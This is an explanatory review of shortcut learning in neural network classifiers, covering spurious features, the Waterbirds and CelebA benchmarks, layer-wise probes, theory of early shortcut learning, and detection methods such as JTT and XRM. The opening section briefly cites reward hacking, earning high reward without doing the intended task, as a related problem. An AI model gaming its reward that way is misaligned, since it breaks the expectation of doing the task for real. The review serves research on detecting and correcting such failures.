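# Detecting shortcut learning in supervised training from training dynamics and layer-wise prediction

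## Shortcuts, supervised training and predictions read from inside a network

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails when the cue it relies on is absent. The standard example is an image classifier that labels a photograph "cow" whenever it contains grass. The classifier scores well when the cows stand in pastures but fails on a cow on a beach. Researchers had already described such failures under other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of its questioners. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these failures under the name shortcut learning and counted reward hacking in reinforcement learning (earning high reward without doing the intended task) as a related problem.

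One way to look for shortcuts is to record when the network gets each example right during training and by which layer its answer is settled. Understanding these measurements requires some knowledge of how training works.

### How a network learns from labelled examples

Supervised training starts from a collection of labelled examples, such as photographs each labelled "cow" or "camel". The network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns the pixels of a photograph into a probability for each label. A loss function scores that output against the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a much higher loss than a hesitant one. To lower the loss, gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss would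 change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

This procedure does not specify how to work out the label. As the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, a network that learns to sort birds receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. If two rules produce the same outputs on the training set, they have the same training loss.

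The formula consists of layers. Each layer takes a vector from the layer before it and computes a new one, called that layer's representation of the input. Early layers are close to the pixels and late layers are close to the output. "Early" and "late" refer here to a layer's position in the network, not to time in training, since the network has all its layers from the start.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

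In the cow example, the animal's shape is a core feature, a property of the input that determines the label in the intended task and stays predictive when conditions change. Grass is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the label in the training photographs but is irrelevant to the task. It becomes a shortcut when the network relies on it.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image recogniser labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were words like "water" and "seashore", and none was "cow". These examples are anecdotal, but the paper's main experiment measured the problem using a classifier trained on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of new animal pictures from the camera locations it had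 trained on and 41.04% of those from other locations. Lighting and viewpoint change along with the background from one camera to the next, so the gap is evidence of poor transfer in general rather than of any one shortcut.

Cows do spend their time on grass in the real world, but other correlations are accidents of data collection. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

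Whether a feature is spurious depends on what somebody wants the network to do. If the task were to name the habitat in a photograph, grass would be the core feature and the cow the spurious one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers closely and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not generalise, because a human would not use it, or because using it would do harm. A correlation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. A measurement can therefore show that a network relies on a feature such as grass, but it cannot establish by itself that the feature is spurious, because that depends on a person's judgement about what the network should use.

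Formal definitions of shortcuts differ in a way that matters for the benchmarks. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, and during deployment it must carry none. If the animal's shape fully determines the label, grass adds no information once the shape is known, so it would not count as spurious even though a network could still rely on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* requires only a correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. This definition covers the grass example and is the one used here.

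### Why ordinary test accuracy hides a shortcut

The usual way to check a trained network is to measure its accuracy on a random part of the data that was set aside before training. The network has not seen these held-out examples, but they come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlations. In an invented example, 95% of the cows in a collection of images stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. One rule identifies the animal by its shape and is right 94% of the time on any background, since some animals are half hidden or far away. Another rule answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and is right 95% of the time.

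| Held-out photographs | Number | Shape rule correct | Grass rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 893 | 950 |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| Camels on sand | 950 | 893 | 950 |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,880 (94%) | 1,900 (95%) |

The grass rule scores higher. On a different set of 2,000 photographs with 500 in each row, the shape rule would still score 94%, but the grass rule would score 50%, no better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar small experiment with drawings of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A simple network easily sorted new drawings with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed.

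The table also shows that the grass rule fails on exactly the 100 photographs whose background suggests the wrong label. Training examples like these are called conflicting examples. Sorting the photographs by background would immediately reveal the failure, even in held-out data from the same source. But someone has to suspect the background first, and some collections contain no conflicting examples.

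### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, recur throughout this literature because their spurious features are known. Both tasks come from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often over water and land. CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity portraits, where the task is to tell blonde hair from non-blonde and the spurious feature is gender. Each combination of label and spurious feature forms a group. The training counts below are from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

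| Dataset | Group | Training images | Spurious feature and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | agree |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | conflict |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | conflict |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | agree |
| CelebA | Non-blonde man | 66,874 | agree |
| CelebA | Non-blonde woman | 71,629 | conflict, weakly |
| CelebA | Blonde woman | 22,880 | agree |
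| CelebA | Blonde man | 1,387 | conflict |

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and CelebA has 162,770. The two datasets are usually paired, but they differ in how well the shortcut predicts the label. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right label for 95% of the training images. In CelebA, a rule that called every woman blonde and every man non-blonde would be right only 55% of the time, because most of the women are not blonde either. Gender is informative mainly for men, 98% of whom are non-blonde. A network can therefore ignore men's hair and still classify almost all of them correctly, but it will get blonde men wrong. Non-blonde women also formally count as conflicting with the shortcut, but they are the largest group in the dataset, so a method that looks for rare exceptions is unlikely to find them.

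The usual yardstick is worst-group accuracy. One computes the share of correct predictions within each group separately and reports the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups *g* of (correct predictions in *g* ÷ examples in *g*)

In the cow table it is 94% for the shape rule and 0% for the grass rule. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common fifty-layer image network, in the standard way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, they measured 94.8% and 41.1%. By the end of training, these networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. The Waterbirds network had fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land but still misclassified many new ones, so the remaining training errors would have revealed almost nothing. When Sagawa and colleagues instead stopped training after a few epochs,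 worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7% on the test set and 7.1% on the training set, so the errors were easy to see in the training data.

Newer results show a similar but milder effect. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% in the worst group for a standard ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Removing the 240 conflicting images, about 5% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy to 33.4%, so those images had greatly limited the network's reliance on the shortcut. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model tested without any training on the task and instructed to ignore the background, reached 86.5% overall and 70.6% in the worst group.

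Using larger models does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 vision-language models. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones were on average 2.6 percentage points better at general image recognition but about half a point worse on their worst CelebA group.

Two datasets give only limited support for general conclusions, however. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods for reducing reliance on spurious features across eight benchmarks. Waterbirds and CelebA were among the more valid benchmarks, but the methods' scores on the two correlated only mildly, and the best method on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++. The paper did not test detectors, but there is no obvious reason to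 expect their results to transfer between datasets more reliably.

### Reading a prediction from a layer

A network gives its answer only at the last layer. To find out what one could already predict from an earlier layer, researchers fit a probe, a simple classifier that takes that layer's representation as input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes. For a representation *h*, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are the probe's weights and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Fitting the probe changes only *W* and *b*, not the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same machine.

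In a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest point probed. The later layers put information about the label into a form that a simple classifier can use. They cannot add to that information, since each layer computes its output from the previous one, starting with the pixels. A low probe error also does not prove that training produced this form, because in a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights lowered the probe error from 8% to 2%.

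A nearest-neighbour probe needs no fitting. It stores the training examples' representations at the chosen layer, finds the few closest to that of a new input, and takes a majority vote among their labels. It can follow a curved boundary between classes, whereas a linear probe is limited to a flat one, but its predictions depend on the distance measure and the number of neighbours used. With a probe of either kind at every layer, one can find the layer from which the predicted label for a photograph stays the same, which prediction depth expresses as a number.

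### Four things that "detection" can mean

Papers on shortcut detection differ in what they aim to detect, and so do the methods that use training dynamics or probes.

A method may show that a dataset gives networks the opportunity to learn a shortcut. For example, counting how many pictures of cows have grass in the background can show this without any network, provided someone has thought to check for grass. The count is little evidence of whether a particular network uses the shortcut. Bell and colleagues give the example of coloured digits whose colour correlates with the label. A network that sees only shades of grey cannot exploit that correlation.

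Whether a network uses a shortcut depends on its decision rule, which can differ between two networks trained on the same data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports tests on datasets with five planted spurious correlations, where the classifiers showed shortcut learning in four cases. The detection method described the sound behind the shortcut clearly in three of those cases and vaguely in the fourth, where it pointed to a continuous sound instead of wind. It did not flag the classifiers that had not learned a shortcut.

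Other methods list the training examples that contradict the shortcut. For Waterbirds, a perfect list would contain 240 of the 4,795 images. One can use the list to repair the network by giving those examples more weight in a second round of training, as Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) describe in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*. But if the data contain no such examples, the correct list is empty even if the network relies heavily on the shortcut.

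Finally, a method may locate the layers that carry the spurious feature. Alain and Bengio note that one can fit a probe to any set of labels, so the labels could be the backgrounds, "water" and "land", instead of the kinds of bird. If the probe succeeds at some layer, that layer contains information about the background. The layers above may still not use it. To find out whether they do, one has to change the background, or its trace in the representation, and see whether the network's prediction changes.

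## Why networks tend to learn shortcuts early in training and in early layers

Detectors that monitor a network during training rely on two claims. The first is that gradient descent learns easy features in fewer steps than hard ones. The second is that a probe can decode easy features from layers close to the input. If the spurious feature is easier than the core feature, the shortcut should appear early in training and in early layers. But one claim can hold without the other. For example, a network may learn a feature in the first epoch and still compute it only in its last layers.

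Researchers call the preference for easy features simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case, which Shah and colleagues constructed in 2020. Each input joined two small images, a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either image alone determined the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their predictions. Larger networks behaved the same way.

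Simplicity can be measured in more than one way, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, distinguishes two measures. By one measure, networks first learn the average input of each class, then how input values vary together, and only later more intricate statistics. By the other, they learn functions that vary slowly with the input before functions that vary quickly. The paper also raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns in natural data tend to be simple. If so, networks might not learn a simple but rare spurious feature early.

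### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the cow photographs, grass may be slightly less predictive than the animal's shape but far more available, since it fills most of the picture.

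To vary predictivity and availability independently, they generated artificial data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*_c for the core feature. Both numbers tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Predictivity is the probability that a number's sign matches the label. The network's input is the sum of two fixed random directions in a 100-dimensional space, one multiplied by *z*ₛ and the other by *z*_c. Multiplying *z*ₛ by a further constant makes the shortcut a larger part of the input and so more available. Passing a feature through a random nonlinear network first also changes its availability, because the trained network then has to undo the scrambling.

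A good classifier should give some weight to both features, so using *z*ₛ is not an error in itself. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of *z*ₛ and *z*_c and calculated:

reliance = (agreement of its decisions with the sign of *z*ₛ) − (agreement with the sign of *z*_c)

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

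Agreement is scaled so that reliance runs from −1, when only the core feature matters, to +1, when only the shortcut does.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

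The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network favoured the larger object even when that object was less predictive. On bird pictures from Waterbirds, the background influenced the network more than its predictivity justified. That result alone does not show that availability explains the excess reliance, because nobody had measured availability separately. The better evidence is that removing the background's colour, or making the bird larger, improved accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted.

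Their theoretical explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how similarly two inputs affect a network's weights. For a very wide network, training is approximately a regression with this fixed function. Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive the resulting predictions are to each feature's amplification *a*. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the direction of the bias is the sign of

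(*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

where *μ* is the distance of each class's average from zero and rises with predictivity. A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature. If the features are equally predictive, the sign is positive whenever their amplifications differ. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, *μ* is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the shortcut needs only about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the proof approximates the kernel and assumes little variation within each class.

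These results describe what trained networks rely on. They do not show when the networks learned it.

### Why the spurious feature grows first

A linear model with two inputs shows the basic reason. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), one input is the label multiplied by a core strength *β*_c, and the other is the spurious feature multiplied by a strength *β*ₛ. Let *q* be the share of conflicting examples. The paper's condition for simplicity bias is

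*β*ₛ(1 − 2*q*) > *β*_c

If both weights start at zero, the two sides of the condition are proportional to the first gradient steps on those weights. Agreeing examples push the spurious weight up and conflicting ones push it down, so its step is scaled by 1 − 2*q*, where *q* is the fraction of conflicting examples. To meet the condition, the spurious feature needs to be 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when 5% of examples conflict, as in Waterbirds, and five times as strong when 40% do. In the paper's simulations, the highest loss on conflicting examples changed markedly where the condition began to hold.

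LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a nonlinear network and a harder core feature. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, −*x*₁*x*₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number, *x*₃, is the spurious feature and equals the label except in a share *q* of the examples. The remaining numbers are random noise. The average inputs of the two classes therefore differ only in *x*₃, while the XOR feature appears only in how *x*₁ and *x*₂ vary together.

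The network has one hidden layer:

*f*(*x*) = average over neurons of *a* · max(0, *w* · *x*)

Each neuron has a vector of input weights *w* and one output weight *a*. All the weights start small and random. Gradient descent trains both layers together on a fresh batch of examples at every step.

At the start of training, some neurons have a spurious weight *w*₃ whose sign differs from that of *a*, so they push the prediction away from what *x*₃ indicates. Gradient descent corrects this in a few steps because *w*₃ starts close to zero, and afterwards every neuron pushes the prediction towards *x*₃.

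Exponential growth follows. The push on *w*₃ is proportional to *a*(½ − *q*), so it points in the helpful direction whenever fewer than half the examples conflict. A larger *w*₃ in turn increases the push on *a*, and the two weights build each other up like compound interest. With a learning rate *η* (the size of each step) and a starting scale *θ*, the growth per step is roughly

change in |*w*₃| ≈ *η*(|*w*₃| + *θ*)

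The part of *w* that helps with XOR can compound at the same rate, but its extra term is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. Only inputs whose noise nearly cancels out inside a neuron give it a net push towards XOR, and these inputs are rare in high dimensions. The spurious feature therefore has a large head start, although nothing suppresses XOR at this stage. After a number of steps proportional to log log *d* / *η*, the network predicts from *x*₃ on almost every input.

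Suppression begins only once the network is confident. Its margin, the output multiplied by the correct label, is now about +*w*₃² on agreeing examples and −*w*₃² on conflicting ones. Under cross-entropy, an example that the network confidently classifies correctly contributes almost no gradient. Agreeing examples make up nearly all the data, so most of the gradient disappears. The growth of *w*₃ slows, and the growth of the XOR part shrinks exponentially as the margin increases.

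By the theorem, with probability approaching one as *d* grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on agreeing examples and 0% on conflicting ones. This holds even after the network has trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature.

The lasting suppression of XOR, unlike the head start, requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log *d*. With a fixed share, *w*₃ stops growing when the network's confidence in the shortcut roughly matches the share of agreeing examples. It can then overshoot and shrink, which may let the network learn XOR. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with *d* = 100 and ten neurons, the shortcut still dominated with 10% conflicting examples, but with a large enough share several neurons learned XOR around step 500. The full proof for a fixed share remains open.

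### What happens once the network learns the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already studied these dynamics experimentally in *Complexity Matters*, using functions whose difficulty they could set. One type is parity, the product of several inputs that are each +1 or −1. Knowing only some of those inputs gives no information about the product, and each input added to the product weakens the initial gradient by a factor of roughly √*n*, where *n* is the total number of inputs. In a typical experiment, the spurious feature was a product of four inputs, the core feature was a product of ten others, and the two agreed in 90% of examples.

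They trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. They measured how closely its predictions followed each feature on balanced data, where the features were unrelated, and how well a probe on the hidden layer could recover each feature.

In the parity experiment, the network learned the spurious feature first and the core feature later. The spurious feature also delayed learning of the core feature, even when the two were almost equally hard. The delay stayed small until the correlation passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Even with 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. This is consistent with the XOR theorem, which applies when the share of conflicting examples is vanishing and training time is limited. When Qiu and colleagues limited the data, slower learning of the core feature also led to worse final performance.

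Much of the delay in learning the core feature occurs because learning the shortcut shrinks the gradient towards that feature. An example's gradient is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label, which is 0.5 for every example before training. Once the network relies on a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and predicts with 90% confidence, this probability is 0.1 for examples where the shortcut is right and 0.9 for those where it is wrong. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the gradient towards the core feature falls to 36% of its original size. With a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, and confidence to match, it falls to about 4%.

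Qiu and colleagues also found that a network can learn the spurious and core features at the same time, which causes problems for detectors. They showed this with staircase functions, which depend on the sign of a sum such as *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Here *x*₁ alone partly predicts the label, so the network can begin learning the core feature immediately and improve it step by step. With a spurious staircase of seven steps and a core staircase of fourteen, the network learned both at once.

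Qiu and colleagues then tried two existing methods that use a network from early in training to pick out conflicting examples. The methods worked well on parity. On the staircases, and on a harder dataset of paired images, the overlap between the selected examples and the true conflicting ones was always less than half of their union. Giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. They argue that the usual benchmarks make such methods look better than they are, because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. They think learning curves on real data look more like those for the staircases than those for parity.

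Second, networks often keep the spurious feature after learning the core feature. When the two features agreed in about 60% of examples, the spurious feature faded from the representation. At higher agreement it remained, even with extended training and regularisation. Different neurons represented the two features, and those representing the spurious one mostly continued to do so. A probe can therefore detect the background in a network that now classifies birds mainly by their shape.

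### Why easy features are readable in early layers

The XOR theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, so it cannot show where in a deep network a feature will appear. However, a feature's complexity sets the minimum depth at which a linear probe can read it. A probe can read a weighted sum of pixels directly from the input, but it can read XOR only after at least one nonlinear layer.

This is also a reason to expect features learned early in training to appear in early layers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that a linear probe recovered an easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the next-to-last layer of an untrained network, so gradient descent only had to connect that information to the output. When networks were trained on the hard feature first and the easy one was added later, the easy feature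 still took up more of the representation. The gap narrowed somewhat, so learning order alone does not explain the easy feature's dominance. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) found that individual examples whose predictions settle in earlier layers also tend to be learned earlier in training.

But the depth at which a trained network makes a feature readable can differ from the feature's minimum depth. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) found that important features in a ResNet-50 became readable at earlier layers as training went on. If core features do the same, a feature found in an early layer late in training may be there because it is important rather than because it is simple.

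Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Shape or Texture* that image networks learned most of their information about object shape in the first few epochs but encoded it largely in the last few layers. Shape is often the core feature, so a detector that treated everything learned in those epochs as a suspected shortcut would often flag shape wrongly.

Image networks trained on ImageNet photographs tend to classify by texture, yet *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that probes on the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an older image network, identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Shape was easier to decode from these layers even though it had less influence on the network's decision.

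### How learning rate, batch size and other settings change the order

The same dataset can produce different signals under different training settings. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested learning rates on artificial data, altered images, and the natural images of CelebA and Waterbirds. Larger learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features across several types of network. Under the proposed mechanism, the network can still learn the shortcut first, but training proceeds differently afterward.

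A large learning rate quickly makes the network's outputs larger and so its predictions more confident, including the wrong ones on examples that conflict with the shortcut. Suppose that 2.5% of the examples in a two-class task conflict with the shortcut, the same share as in two of the altered datasets. If the network follows the shortcut with 73% confidence, the conflicting examples account for about 10% of the total loss. At 99.3% confidence, they account for about 95%, so they dominate the updates and push the network away from the shortcut. With a small learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the conflicting examples.

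Barsbey and colleagues found that final accuracy on balanced data correlated closely with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training. This correlation supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the learning rate also affects many other things. A detector that uses a fixed checkpoint, such as the end of the first epoch, may therefore catch the shortcut at one learning rate and miss it at another.

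Batch size may matter for a different reason. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model each training example as a player whose strategy is to push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. More players adopt whichever strategy reduces the loss more. In this model, computing each update from the full dataset eventually favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature.

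One test of the prediction used coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variation in the pixels and digit class for 16.61%, which fits the idea that networks first pick up whatever varies most. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients still separated by colour, and test accuracy was 97.10%. After training with batches of 128, the gradients separated by digit class, and test accuracy was 98.06%. The test data contained the same colour correlation, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence about the shortcut. The theory also assumes that separate core and shortcut subnetworks exist. The XOR theorem does not settle the question, because its batches are so large that they contain little randomness.

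Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can stop a network from learning one feature before another. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser, on digits with an added spurious pixel. Gradient descent learned the dominant feature first, while Muon learned both at the same time. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, which made the digit the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

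The amount of training data also affects whether a network prefers a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a good rule keeps the combined length of its description and the list of its errors short. For a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, recording the errors takes about 0.29 bits per example. If a perfect core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 35,000 examples. Networks trained on partly artificial data moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

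### When an early signal should point to a shortcut

The most important condition for early shortcut learning is that the spurious feature is much more available than the core feature. Waterbirds appears to meet this condition, which fits the very low worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured after a few epochs. If the core feature is easier to learn, the network learns the correct rule early, and the spurious feature may do no harm. A network can also learn broad structure early without using a shortcut. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) showed that deep linear networks learn coarse distinctions between categories before fine ones. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* describes a setting in which simplicity bias greatly improves performance on new data.

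Examples that conflict with the shortcut should be rare but present. If there are many, the shortcut is only weakly correlated with the label, and the network may no longer learn it first. If there are none, as with the digits and vehicles, the network can rely completely on the shortcut without learning any training example late because of it.

The measurement also has to come after the network has learned to follow the shortcut but before it has learned the core feature or memorised the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that errors recorded before the spurious feature dominates may not identify the conflicting examples. The timing and length of this window depend on the training settings, so using several checkpoints is safer than using one. Staircase-like tasks may have no such window.

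Signals based on depth work only under further conditions. The core feature must require more layers than the spurious one and must not have moved into the early layers by the time of the measurement. The network must also still be using the spurious feature that the probe detects. This is far from certain when networks keep such features long after learning the core one.

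## Detecting shortcuts from a network's outputs early in training

The simplest way to detect a shortcut is to train a network briefly and list the training examples it misclassifies. If the network has learned the shortcut and little else, most of these should be examples that conflict with the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a two-stage method, JTT. The first stage trains a network normally for a limited number of epochs. The second trains another network on the same data, but with each example the first network misclassified repeated many times per epoch.

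JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss and needs a group label for every training image, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

However, the error list also contained many images that agree with the shortcut. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group was in the list. Combined with the Waterbirds counts, their figures imply a list of about 260 images. It included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 70 of the 184 landbirds on water, which conflict with the shortcut, but also about 135 waterbirds on water, which agree with it. Liu and colleagues suspect label imbalance is the cause, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. On CelebA, where blonde hair is rare, about three-quarters of the list were blonde women, who also agree with the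 shortcut. These extra images help with the repair, since JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 80.7% without the waterbirds on water. But an error list that mixes rare labels with conflicting examples is weak evidence of a shortcut.

Wrong labels cause further false alarms. Mislabelled examples also tend to have a high loss, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. An error-based method therefore selects them too, and the second round of training gives their wrong labels more weight.

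### Why the stopping time matters

The error list is useful only after the network has learned the shortcut and before it fits the examples that conflict with it. Once the network fits those examples, the list is empty. The conflicting examples themselves push the network towards fitting them. In one setting with a strong shortcut, *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) measured 9 to 17 times as much gradient from them as from the examples that agree with the shortcut.

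On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse when it trained for much less or much more. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that earlier methods of this kind reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with exact early stopping and 68% without it.

Liu and colleagues chose the epoch by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training, with settings tuned using group labels, did better on both datasets. JTT needs no group labels for the training set, but someone must still suspect the shortcut in advance and label some validation images for it. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, but with half as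 many, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%. Delzer and Bender (2026) did not test JTT in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, but they found that tuning other correction methods becomes unreliable when the validation set contains very few conflicting examples.

One way to reduce the problem is to judge each example with a network that has not trained on it. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, did this for text before JTT appeared. They first planted a shortcut in MultiNLI, a collection of 392,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a number to 30% of the pairs, and in 60% to 90% of those the number indicated the correct label. BERT, a pre-trained language model, soon reached 100% accuracy on test pairs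 where the number indicated the correct label and nearly 0% where it indicated a wrong one.

For the real shortcuts in MultiNLI, they trained a copy of BERT for three epochs on only 2,000 pairs and applied it to the remaining pairs, which it could not have memorised. They then trained the main model with each pair weighted by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the small-sample model assigned to the correct label. They chose the sample size and number of epochs so that the small-sample model got 60% to 70% of the unseen pairs right and made more than 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9. The procedure requires no group labels.

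On HANS, a test set where two sentences can share all their words without one implying the other, the main model's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.6%. A version designed around the known word-overlap shortcut reached 69.2%. Most of the gains came with lower accuracy on ordinary test data, probably because the method also gave less weight to many useful examples. The small-sample models were fairly stable across ten random seeds, though in a rare case one learned nothing and guessed at random.

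Pezeshki and colleagues' own method, XRM, applies the idea of unseen examples to the whole dataset by training two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM usually replaces that example's label with the wrong prediction. In a two-class task, it does so with probability 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the network's confidence, so a mistake made with 95% confidence changes the label 90% of the time. The changed labels push both networks further towards the shortcut. After training, XRM lists every example that at least one network misclassified. It selects its settings by counting the changed labels, so it needs neither early stopping nor group labels. Group DRO trained on the resulting groups reached 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, slightly more than with the human group labels.

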